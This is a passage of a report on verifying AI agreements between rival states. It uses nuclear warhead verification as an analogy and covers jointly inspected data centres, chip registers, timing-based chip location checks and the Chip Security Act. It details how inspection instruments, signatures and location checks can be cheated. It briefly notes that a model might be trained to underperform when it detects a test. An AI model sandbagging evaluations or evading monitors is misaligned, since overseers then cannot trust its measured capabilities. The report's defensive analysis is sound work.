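Network taps are ordinary commercial products. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices of one type to copy and timestamp its traffic, and traders sometimes have reason to hide what they did. The DiFR software is public and works with vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Cankaya has also released the GPU emulator.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two companies' attempts to combine such parts. Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps and DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200 accelerators. Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo's account gives no results from either project.

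The gateway in which each side watches the other's equipment has only been designed and simulated. Cankaya notes in a draft that nobody has built an active warden into the circuits of a reprogrammable chip, which would give an attacker less software to exploit than the existing version on a network switch. No one has shown over a network that a timing test can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's. Cankaya and colleagues think a first demonstration of the gateway would need only one AI server, one gateway and one machine to re-run the samples, but they expect physical security to become the main difficulty at full scale.

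## Checking a secret object without revealing it

The secure facility that re-runs a sample of a data centre's work has to handle the underlying data. A prover may accept that for ordinary traffic, but some objects are too secret for the other side to measure at all. The classic case is a nuclear warhead. If two states agree to dismantle some of their warheads, the verifier needs to know that the object in the container is a real one, because the prover could otherwise dismantle a dummy and hide the weapon. But the prover must not reveal how the weapon is built.

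In 1989 the Soviet Union let independent American scientists measure the gamma rays from one of its warheads. The resulting publications probably still offer the most precise public knowledge of how a real weapon is built, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026). Treaties between Washington and Moscow focused on missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count without looking inside a warhead. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) notes that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another.

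### Who handles the instrument last

Both the prover and the verifier must be able to trust the instrument. In arms control, *certification* is how the prover makes sure the instrument will not reveal secrets, and *authentication* is how the verifier makes sure it gives accurate results. Either is fairly easy alone. Doing both is harder, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. Whoever handles the instrument last before the measurement could alter it, so both sides want to be last.

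Under one proposal, the two sides design the instrument together, and the prover then certifies several identical copies. The verifier uses one, picked at random, and takes another home to examine, as under the "choose or keep" rule for seals. The copy taken home never measures a warhead, so it contains no secrets.

Suppose there are ten copies and the verifier can recognise a doctored one by examining it. A prover who doctors all ten is certain to be caught. The prover's best plan is to doctor five, which gives a 28% chance that the verifier measures with a doctored copy and examines a clean one. If the verifier takes home four copies to examine instead of one, the prover's best chance falls to 11%.

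Kowitt and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement, in which the verifier supplies n copies and the prover checks all but two, destroying them in the process. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. That figure is right if a cheating verifier needs both remaining copies to be doctored. But one doctored copy may be enough to leak a secret, and any given copy out of ten has a 20% chance of surviving.

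### A red light or a green light

The traditional way to protect the secret is an *information barrier*. An instrument measures the warhead in detail, a computer compares the result with agreed criteria, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) describes a version that also blocks signals from outside and erases its data if someone opens it while a secret item is present.

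The criteria may be simple attributes, such as the presence of plutonium above an agreed mass. The drawback, according to Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), is that the prover then knows exactly which substitutions will pass. If the threshold were 2 kilograms and the warhead held 4, the prover could remove almost half the plutonium and still pass. The alternative is to compare the item with a *template*, a detailed fingerprint of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This comparison is much harder to cheat, but the fingerprint is secret.

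The prover worries that the box stores or transmits the measurement, while the verifier worries about a "hidden switch", a feature that turns the light green on some secret cue. Kouzes and Fuller warn that ordinary testing cannot be relied on to find such a switch. The box could give correct answers for a hundred known samples because nobody had given the cue. Volkswagen's software passed official tests for a similar reason. Searching the chips directly is not feasible at present, since they contain millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

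Some researchers have therefore tried computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger. Kowitt and colleagues gave up digital electronics. Their instrument fires pulses of neutrons at the object and times their arrival two metres away. Slower neutrons arrive later, so the arrival time shows their energy, and uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons of particular energies. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows, one where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one where it doesn't, and shows the count on a row of lights. The circuit has about 500 ordinary components, each big enough to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal.

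The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam is meant to stop an inspector from inferring the object's composition from the ratio. The comparison was easy because the samples were near opposite extremes of enrichment, and the main result excludes measurements from days when the neutron source was unsteady. The simple circuit also does not authenticate the detector and cables attached to it.

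### Detectors with a head start

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a test that never records the secret. It carries out a zero-knowledge proof, an idea from mathematics, with physical objects. The detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny superheated droplets. A droplet set off by a neutron becomes a visible bubble that stays in the gel, so the detectors need no electronics.

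With illustrative numbers for one detector, the test works like this:

1. The two sides agree that the detector should finish with about 5,000 bubbles, the number it would collect with nothing in the beam.
2. The prover knows that a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 1,200 bubbles at this position. It secretly gives the detector a head start, or *preload*, of about 3,800 and covers it so that nobody can see them.
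3. The neutron beam passes through the warhead and adds about 1,200 more.
4. The inspector counts about 5,000.

Neutron counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average count, or 71 in this case. An inspector who counts 5,043 learns nothing about the warhead, because both sides knew in advance roughly what a genuine item would give. If the prover has altered the item so that it adds only 900 bubbles, the total is about 4,700, more than four standard deviations too low.

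The preload has to vary randomly too. If it were exactly 3,800 every time, the only variation would come from the 1,200 bubbles added during the test, and the standard deviation would be 35 instead of 71. An inspector who collected many readings could square the standard deviation to recover the secret number, 1,200. The prover avoids this by using neutrons to make the preload as well. The two variances then add up to 5,000, whatever the warhead contributed.

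A dishonest prover could adjust the preload to suit the fake, since a preload of 4,100 plus the fake's 900 also makes 5,000. To prevent this, the prover must offer two detectors, and the inspector decides which one goes on the suspect item and which on a reference warhead. If the prover has prepared one detector for each, the inspector will mismatch them half the time, giving readings near 4,700 and 5,300. The prover's chance of escaping detection in five such rounds is about 3%. The prover could instead set both preloads halfway between the two values, at 3,950, which gives readings of 4,850 and 5,150. Each is only two standard deviations from 5,000, but the same bias across many detectors would be obvious.

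The prover can also present several fakes at once. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) considers ten items, one of which is the reference. The prover's best strategy is to make the other nine fake and prepare nine false preloads to match. The prover escapes detection if the inspector puts the only true preload on the reference, which has a 10% chance. If the test also misses 10% of mismatches, the chance of escape rises to 19%. Repeating the test reduces this chance.

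### From steel cubes to plutonium

Philippe and colleagues built a small version with seven detectors and an arrangement of aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. Each detector finished with about 1,200 bubbles. The genuine arrangement gave a flat result, consistent with chance. The test easily caught a reversed arrangement, and also caught arrangements with one steel cube added or removed. But when the researchers replaced one steel cube with an aluminium one, the reading was only mildly unusual. A genuine item would give a reading at least that unusual about once in 77 tests. An agreement that rejected items at the 5% level would have caught this fake, but one using the 1% level would have passed it. The experiment used no nuclear material and viewed the cubes from a single direction.

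*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a test based on absorption at particular neutron energies, which Kowitt's group also used later. A filter in the beam disguises the result. The inspector could still infer the combined mass and isotopes of the object and the filter, but no more, so the secrecy is weaker than the bubble test is meant to provide. The experiment needed a large neutron facility, and the method was intended for disassembled plutonium components because whole weapons would need a more intense source.

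A system from Sandia, described in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025), replaces the preload with a patterned mask and measures neutrons that the items themselves emit. The pattern on one side of the mask is the reverse of the pattern on the opposite side, so two identical items produce a steady count as the mask turns. A count outside agreed limits raises an alarm. In twenty laboratory trials, the alarm rates for one kind of comparison matched the model's predictions. *Zero-Knowledge Protocol Imaging for Future Arms Control Treaties* (Gilbert, Fiedler and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a design with a mask directly on the screen that forms the image. Both designs are easier to operate than hundreds of secretly preloaded tubes, but neither has yet been used on a real warhead between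 governments that distrust each other.

### Identical to what?

The bubble test can show that items match each other, but not that any of them is a warhead. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by an earlier Sandia group (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues), points out that every item could pass even if all the containers were empty. The verifier therefore needs one reference warhead that it trusts for some other reason.

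In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest that inspectors choose the reference warhead at random from a deployed missile. A warhead chosen this way is likely to be real, because a state that armed its missiles with dummies would weaken its own deterrent. But the reference has to be present at every later test, so seals and guards must protect it for years. If someone replaced it with a fake, matching fakes could pass every test after that.

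Marleau and colleagues also found that the secrecy is fragile. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the detector still shows its preload of 3,800, and the inspector can subtract that from 5,000 to get the object's own count. The inspector would reasonably want to see the equipment reject a known fake, but this test can also reveal the secret. An inspector who knows that the fake adds 900 can work out the preload from a reading of 4,700.

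Repeated tests can also expose small errors. Suppose a slight misalignment always adds 10 bubbles to one detector. The inspector can't detect this in a single test, but after 400 tests the average is accurate to within about 3.5 bubbles, enough to show that an edge of some component lies there. Both groups suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, which hides where a discrepancy occurred.

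Fichtlscherer and colleagues studied the same danger in a different design, where each X-ray measurement returns one number instead of an image. In simulations they reconstructed spheres with up to three layers from 1,030 such numbers. They left out the foil that would disguise real readings, and assumed that the object was perfectly round with a known centre, so an actual warhead would be harder to reconstruct. Even so, an agreement should limit both the number of measurements and what each one reveals.

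### Messages inside signatures

Signing the result creates another way to leak secrets. In the late 1970s the United States considered letting the Soviet Union check how many missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets would have needed signed messages that the Americans could not forge. Gustavus Simmons, then working on Sandia's seismic stations, realised that the signatures could reveal the missiles' locations.

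A device can send hidden information when a message has more than one valid signature. Choosing between two signatures sends one bit, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. The message is still accurate, and anyone who checks the signature finds it valid. Simmons called this a *subliminal channel*.

Many modern signature schemes mix a fresh random number into each signature, so the same message has an enormous number of valid signatures. A rigged device can sign a message repeatedly until the last ten bits of the signature match the ten bits it is meant to leak, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. The US Digital Signature Standard, which Sandia's test-ban module used, could carry more hidden data. A recipient who also held the signing key could recover the whole random number, about 160 bits in the original version, so the sender could use nearly all of it for a hidden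 message.

One remedy is a scheme in which every message has exactly one valid signature. In the toy RSA example with the public key (33, 3), 16 is the only number below 33 whose cube leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, so the signer cannot choose between signatures. Another remedy is for both sides to generate the random number together, as they do at the data-centre gateway. Neither remedy stops a device from signalling by delaying or omitting messages, which is the same problem as a covert channel in a network. MacArthur and colleagues set a stricter rule for instruments near warheads, banning sealed boxes from either side and all secret keys. That rule removes the channel, but the verifier then needs another way to protect the data after the measurement.

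### A data centre that both sides have inspected

An AI model poses a similar conflict. Its developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the verifier may want to keep the test questions secret, because the developer could train the model to pass them or because they describe dangerous biology. A zero-knowledge proof could protect the weights, but for the largest models it still takes far too much computation.

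Harack and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data center", a facility whose hardware and software both sides have checked and which can compute on secret data. They judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. An evaluation there might go as follows:

1. Each side examines a random sample of the chips, and both watch the installation and seal the building.
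2. The developer commits to its model's weights and the verifier commits to its questions.
3. Both load their data, and the facility runs a program that both have read.
4. The facility releases only the agreed result, after each side has checked that the message contains nothing else.
5. Both sides watch the facility erase its memory, or destroy the drives.

The size of a test's result limits how much information it can leak. A pass or fail carries one bit, and a score between 0 and 1,000 carries about ten bits. A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, so a dishonest test program could not leak the weights through scores. It could still leak a short secret, such as a few numbers that describe how the developer designed the model. The parties should therefore limit the number of tests, as with warheads.

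Checking a model also requires a trusted reference, because a developer could bring a harmless model to the facility and run a different one for its customers. A commitment to the weights helps only if the verifier can connect it with the model in use, for instance by re-running a sample of recorded traffic with the committed weights. This serves the same purpose as taking the reference warhead from a deployed missile. Even if the model is the right one, the developer may have trained it to do badly when it detects a test.

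Early trials have tested the software side of this idea. The non-profit OpenMined worked with the AI developer Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute on a pilot in which a protected processor ran an evaluation while hiding the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. The pilot used a small public model and public biology questions in place of real secrets. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge ran standard tests on an openly available language model inside one of Amazon's protected environments and produced signed results. Both trials relied on attestation, so they show that such an evaluation can run, but not that two hostile states could trust the building that houses the hardware.

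### What a jointly witnessed score can settle

A recent proposal illustrates how such a facility could be used. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested industry-wide limits on AI development, with *perplexity* as the shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

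OpenAI measures perplexity on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training. It reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier.

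Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and several objections. One was that each company tests on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. A jointly inspected facility could solve this by running every company's model on the same unseen text. The facility would also have to correct for how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 225 on a passage of 1,000 characters. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.13, although they predict the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character gives 0.225 for both.

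The facility could then establish that a particular set of weights got a particular score on a particular text. Showing that these are the right weights would be harder than usual, because the proposed measure applies to a model before its later stages of training. Customers use the finished model, so their traffic would not identify the earlier one. The developer would have to show that the finished model was trained from the earlier one, perhaps by letting the verifier repeat parts of the training. The developer would also have a reason to submit a worse model, since a bad score would let it continue under a limit of this kind, and it is easy to make a model predict badly.

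Kaplan's other main objection is to perplexity as a measure. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal capability index puts them at 127 and 142.5. The difference came from training after the stage that perplexity measures, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. Kaplan argues that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more of this later training, which could be more dangerous. Trusting the facility would not answer this objection, because both scores could be genuine.

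Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026) reports that Anthropic would rather compare several measures at once. That would make a limit harder to evade, and the facility could test finished models as easily as earlier ones. But each extra test would reveal a little more about the model, and the parties would still have to agree on which combination of scores is dangerous. Kaplan also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. They could notice a new training method that no agreed test measures, but they would see many of the secrets that a jointly inspected facility is meant to protect. Companies in one country might accept a trusted evaluator on these terms, but rival states probably would not accept each other's evaluators.

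## Finding and locating all the devices an agreement covers

A jointly inspected facility can test only the models that developers bring to it, and a gateway can record only the traffic of the data centre it surrounds. If a state declares 20 data centres and secretly runs another, even perfect checks of the 20 will not reveal it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, nuclear inspectors checked the facilities Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme.

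### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, about twice a year and accounted for all the reactor fuel Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they discovered a weapons programme that employed thousands of people and had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods at once. Some of the work took place at sites Iraq had never declared, and some in buildings at Tuwaitha near those the inspectors had been visiting.

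The inspectors' routine access covered only agreed points in places where Iraq had declared nuclear material. They could ask for a special inspection elsewhere if they had grounds for suspicion, but the list of declared fuel was accurate, so it gave them none.

The agency's member states responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that more than 140 states have since brought into force. A state that accepts it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges. It must report exports of specialised equipment, which the agency can compare with what the importing state declares. Inspectors can visit many more places with 24 hours' notice, and need to give only two hours' notice to visit other buildings at a site where they are already working.

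Nuclear inspectors can also wipe surfaces and send the dust to a laboratory. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop before it let inspectors take samples there, but the laboratories still found particles of enriched uranium that did not fit Iran's account. AI accelerators leave no such dust. If someone removed 10,000 of them, inspectors who arrived a month later would find only an empty room with a lot of wiring. An agreement on AI would therefore depend more on declarations that the verifier can check against each other. Chips suit this better than nuclear material in one respect, since anyone can count them exactly, while a plant that processes tonnes of powder and liquid always has some measurement error.

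### An account for every chip

Inspectors can check for missing accelerators the way a warehouse checks its stock, by comparing the number a state should have with the number they can find. Suppose a state starts the year with 500,000 accelerators, makes 200,000, imports 100,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 30,000. Each of these figures needs its own evidence. If they are correct, the state should have 720,000 accelerators at the end of the year. If inspectors can find only 705,000, the state has to explain the other 15,000.

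Production is currently the easiest stage to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. A verifier can compare these firms' records. If each accelerator uses six stacks of memory and the memory makers have shipped 6.6 million stacks, a declared output of one million accelerators leaves 600,000 stacks unexplained, enough for another 100,000 accelerators.

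However, production records don't reveal the real customer, even if they count every chip correctly. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

Each chip also needs an identity that is hard to change. Smugglers relabel chips, so a printed serial number is not enough. The signing key that the maker puts into each processor for attestation is better, since the chip can use it to answer a challenge.

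When a chip changes hands, the seller and the buyer should both report the transfer, and the register should treat the seller as responsible until the two reports match. Resale is the weak point. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, describes the usual smuggling route. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found in September 2026 that restricted NVIDIA chips were still reaching China through South-East Asia, and that Chinese universities were also acquiring them.

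*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's CSET, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, however many times it is resold. Otherwise the last recorded owner may be a company that no longer exists.

Inspectors need two kinds of spot check. To find missing chips, they pick chips at random from the register and ask to see them. As with traffic records, a few hundred checks will probably find at least one missing chip if 1% are gone. To find chips that were never registered, they pick chips at random from the racks and look them up in the register.

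A state can best hide working chips by reporting them as scrapped, because real chips do fail. If it owns a million accelerators and scraps 5% a year, it writes off 50,000, and it could declare 10,000 working ones dead and move them to a hidden site. A chip should therefore stay on the register until an inspector has seen its remains and matched them to its identity, and a box of crushed circuit boards shouldn't count as proof.

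Nobody has kept an account like this so far. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mixture of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The account's opening figure would therefore be uncertain.

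### How a reply time limits distance

Between inspections, a verifier can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed this for export controls. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, the signals are easy to fake and often cannot get through a data centre's walls.

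The verifier keeps trusted "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the landmark measures the time until the signature arrives. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond. A round trip of 1 ms therefore allows 200 km of travel in total, so the chip can be at most 100 km away. In general, if the round trip takes T milliseconds and the chip needs at least t of them to compute the signature, the distance is at most

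100 × (T − t) km.

The reply time gives only an upper limit on a chip's distance from the landmark. A chip next to the landmark can wait 20 ms before replying and look as if it might be 2,000 km away, but no chip can make its signal arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is in the permitted area, but a slow reply doesn't show whether the chip is inside or outside it.

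Real networks make the limit looser. Suppose a chip is 300 km from a landmark, but the cables between them follow a 900 km route and the equipment along the way adds 2 ms. The reply takes 11 ms, so the verifier can say only that the chip is within 1,100 km. Congestion also adds delays that change from minute to minute, and the forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* notes that these could cause false alarms. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, because congestion never makes a signal faster. It can shorten a permanently indirect route only by placing a landmark closer to the chip.

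How much this matters depends on how far the landmark is from the territory it has to rule out. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,800 km from the Chinese mainland and Hainan, so any reply to a landmark there in under 18 ms shows that the device is in neither place. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there needs a reply within 1.4 ms to rule out China, which leaves almost no time for detours.

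The figure of 100 km per millisecond also assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio waves travel about 50% faster through air, and financial traders already use chains of microwave towers to save a few milliseconds. The verifier should allow 150 km per millisecond for a state that could build such a link.

The system would be cheap. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer later cited an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is only about 4% of the $300 million that a smuggled shipment of 10,000 GPUs would be worth at $30,000 each.

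### Locating the chip as well as its key

The reply proves only that something holding the chip's secret key is nearby. If a smuggler extracts the key and emails it to someone in Kuala Lumpur, an ordinary computer there can answer every challenge while the chip works in Shenzhen. The same computer could answer for thousands of chips at once, although the smuggler would have to extract a separate key from each chip, which is slow.

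Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying the chip by its physical quirks instead. (Happel's company, TamperSec, also makes the enclosures described earlier.) The method treats an ordinary GPU as a kind of physically unclonable function:

1. The verifier sends a number called a seed.
2. Many parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter. The seed determines which threads take part and how long each one waits.
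3. Tiny manufacturing differences influence the order in which they reach the counter. The GPU returns that order as its fingerprint.
4. The verifier compares it with fingerprints for the same seed that it recorded before the chip was sold, and also checks how long the reply took.

The verifier uses each seed only once, to prevent replays.

Tee and Happel tested 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs rented from a cloud service, running each one ten times on each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They treated eight of each ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a lower confidence bound of 98.5%.

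The result is promising, but 24 chips is a very small sample. A smuggler with access to 100,000 chips could search for one with a similar fingerprint to leave behind as a decoy. The researchers have also not tested whether the fingerprints survive shipping, restarts, ageing or changes in temperature.

Timing is a harder problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the delays used to measure distance. A 1% variation in run time is 29 ms, equivalent to 2,900 km. An owner who overclocked the chip to finish 1% sooner could hide a move of the same distance. The fingerprint could still expose a decoy that holds only a stolen key, but it cannot yet show which country the real chip is in.

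Registration would also require the maker to run every chip for about 100 minutes before selling it, because a weekly check for five years needs 260 seeds, with eight recorded runs for each.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an approach without landmarks, in which systems regularly confirm to each other that they are still together. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group. This would expose the theft of a few servers, but not the 10,000-GPU shipments that go straight into a new data centre.

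### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require something like this by law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced AI chip that leaves the country. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The bill does not prescribe a technology, but the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. Exporters would also have to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip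 is where it should be, and when they find evidence of tampering.

Audits make sense for data centres with no internet connection, where a landmark cannot reach the chips. But a regulator would learn very little about a shell company in Malaysia from an exporter's signed statement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, which gives an owner time to bring chips back before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the same objection applies to announced calibrations of a chimney monitor.

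The industry's public and private positions seem to differ. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted differently in technical discussions with him. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, by Foster's account, they replied "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked it to confirm the account.

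Foster has an interest in the bill, so the quotation alone is weak evidence. Better evidence comes from researchers, who have demonstrated location checks on H100s, and from NVIDIA, which in December 2025 announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The association has a stronger case for the word "untested", since nobody has run such a system against smugglers who were trying to defeat it.

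Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking cannot work at scale because chips sit inside servers, often within complicated layers of infrastructure. This is a fair objection to tracking chips through warehouses, where they are switched off, but it is less persuasive once a chip is running, because the reply time used to locate it does not depend on who owns the rack. A more serious limitation is that a chip's location does not show who is using it. For example, a company in Beijing can rent a GPU in Singapore that has never left its approved building.

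CSET is more favourable but still cautious. It considers timed replies, backed by physical inspections, the best available method, and expects them to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also finds significant shortcomings that it thinks the debate has neglected. One difficulty is that a smuggled chip can fail to reply. The regulator then knows the chip is missing, but the chip may already be in China, and somebody has to investigate. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to require ten extra officials, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031, and to lead to penalties for very few additional people or firms.

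The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Support had grown after NVIDIA's chief executive faced questions in Congress about smuggling. US prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of NVIDIA, was involved in diverting chips to China, which the company denies.

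Even if the Act works perfectly, it will cover only chips subject to American export rules. It does not apply to chips that stay in the United States or to those that Chinese companies make for themselves, and an agreement between the two countries would have to include both kinds of chip.

### Searching for undeclared sites

The register can show that chips are missing, but the verifier still has to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the whole task into keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus mostly on monitored chips. They consider finding hidden chips the hardest part, because smaller data centres give weaker signs of their presence.

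They measure size in H100-equivalents, the computing power of that many H100 chips.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

A verifier can start with satellites, which it can use without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of towers beside such a small building looks odd. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip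 limit rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Power and cooling set the limit, so it will rise as chips improve. If a new accelerator does twice as much work per watt, a 10 MW site will hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s.

Electricity records have a similar limit and require the power company's cooperation. Unlike most offices, a data centre draws a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency sites, some drawing hundreds of megawatts. A hidden site drawing 0.1 MW would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. Ansari adds that no published study has measured how often a search based on power use would raise false alarms.

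Whether these limits are good enough depends on what the agreement bans. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10²¹ operations in 120 days. Four proposals in the comparison cap total training compute, and the two most permissive prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A violator would need about 240,000 H100s to reach that cap in 120 days, and a site of that size is very hard to hide. The strictest proposal sets its cap at 10²⁴, which takes only about 240 H100s, and a site that small could look like a small office building from the air.

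A determined state will also hide the signs. Iraq supplied one of its uranium enrichment plants, at Tarmiya, through a buried power cable from a substation several kilometres away, and left out the security fence that usually marks a secret site. A state today could put accelerators inside a working smelter, which already has the power supply and the cooling. This would disguise the site in both satellite images and electricity records, so a verifier should not treat the two as independent checks. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers cannot rule out even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them.

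People and paperwork are harder to disguise in this way. An Iraqi defector helped inspectors find his country's enrichment programme in 1991, and in 2002 an exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Secret sites are also more likely to be reported when more people know about them. If 200 people know about a site and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. A government can lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families, so an agreement would have to offer informants a safe place to live as well as a reward.

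A verifier can use supply-chain records to work out how many chips have no known owner. If that number is a million, no hidden cluster can exceed a million chips. This limit is useless by itself, because satellites can already spot clusters of 10,000, but it falls with every chip that investigators trace. If the register covers all new production, the hidden stock also stops growing. Suppose that stock holds 5% of the world's AI computing power when the agreement starts, and the world total then doubles every year. Its share would fall to about 0.6% after three years. However, the hidden chips would be as capable as before, and better training methods could make them more dangerous.

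### Is the opportunity temporary?

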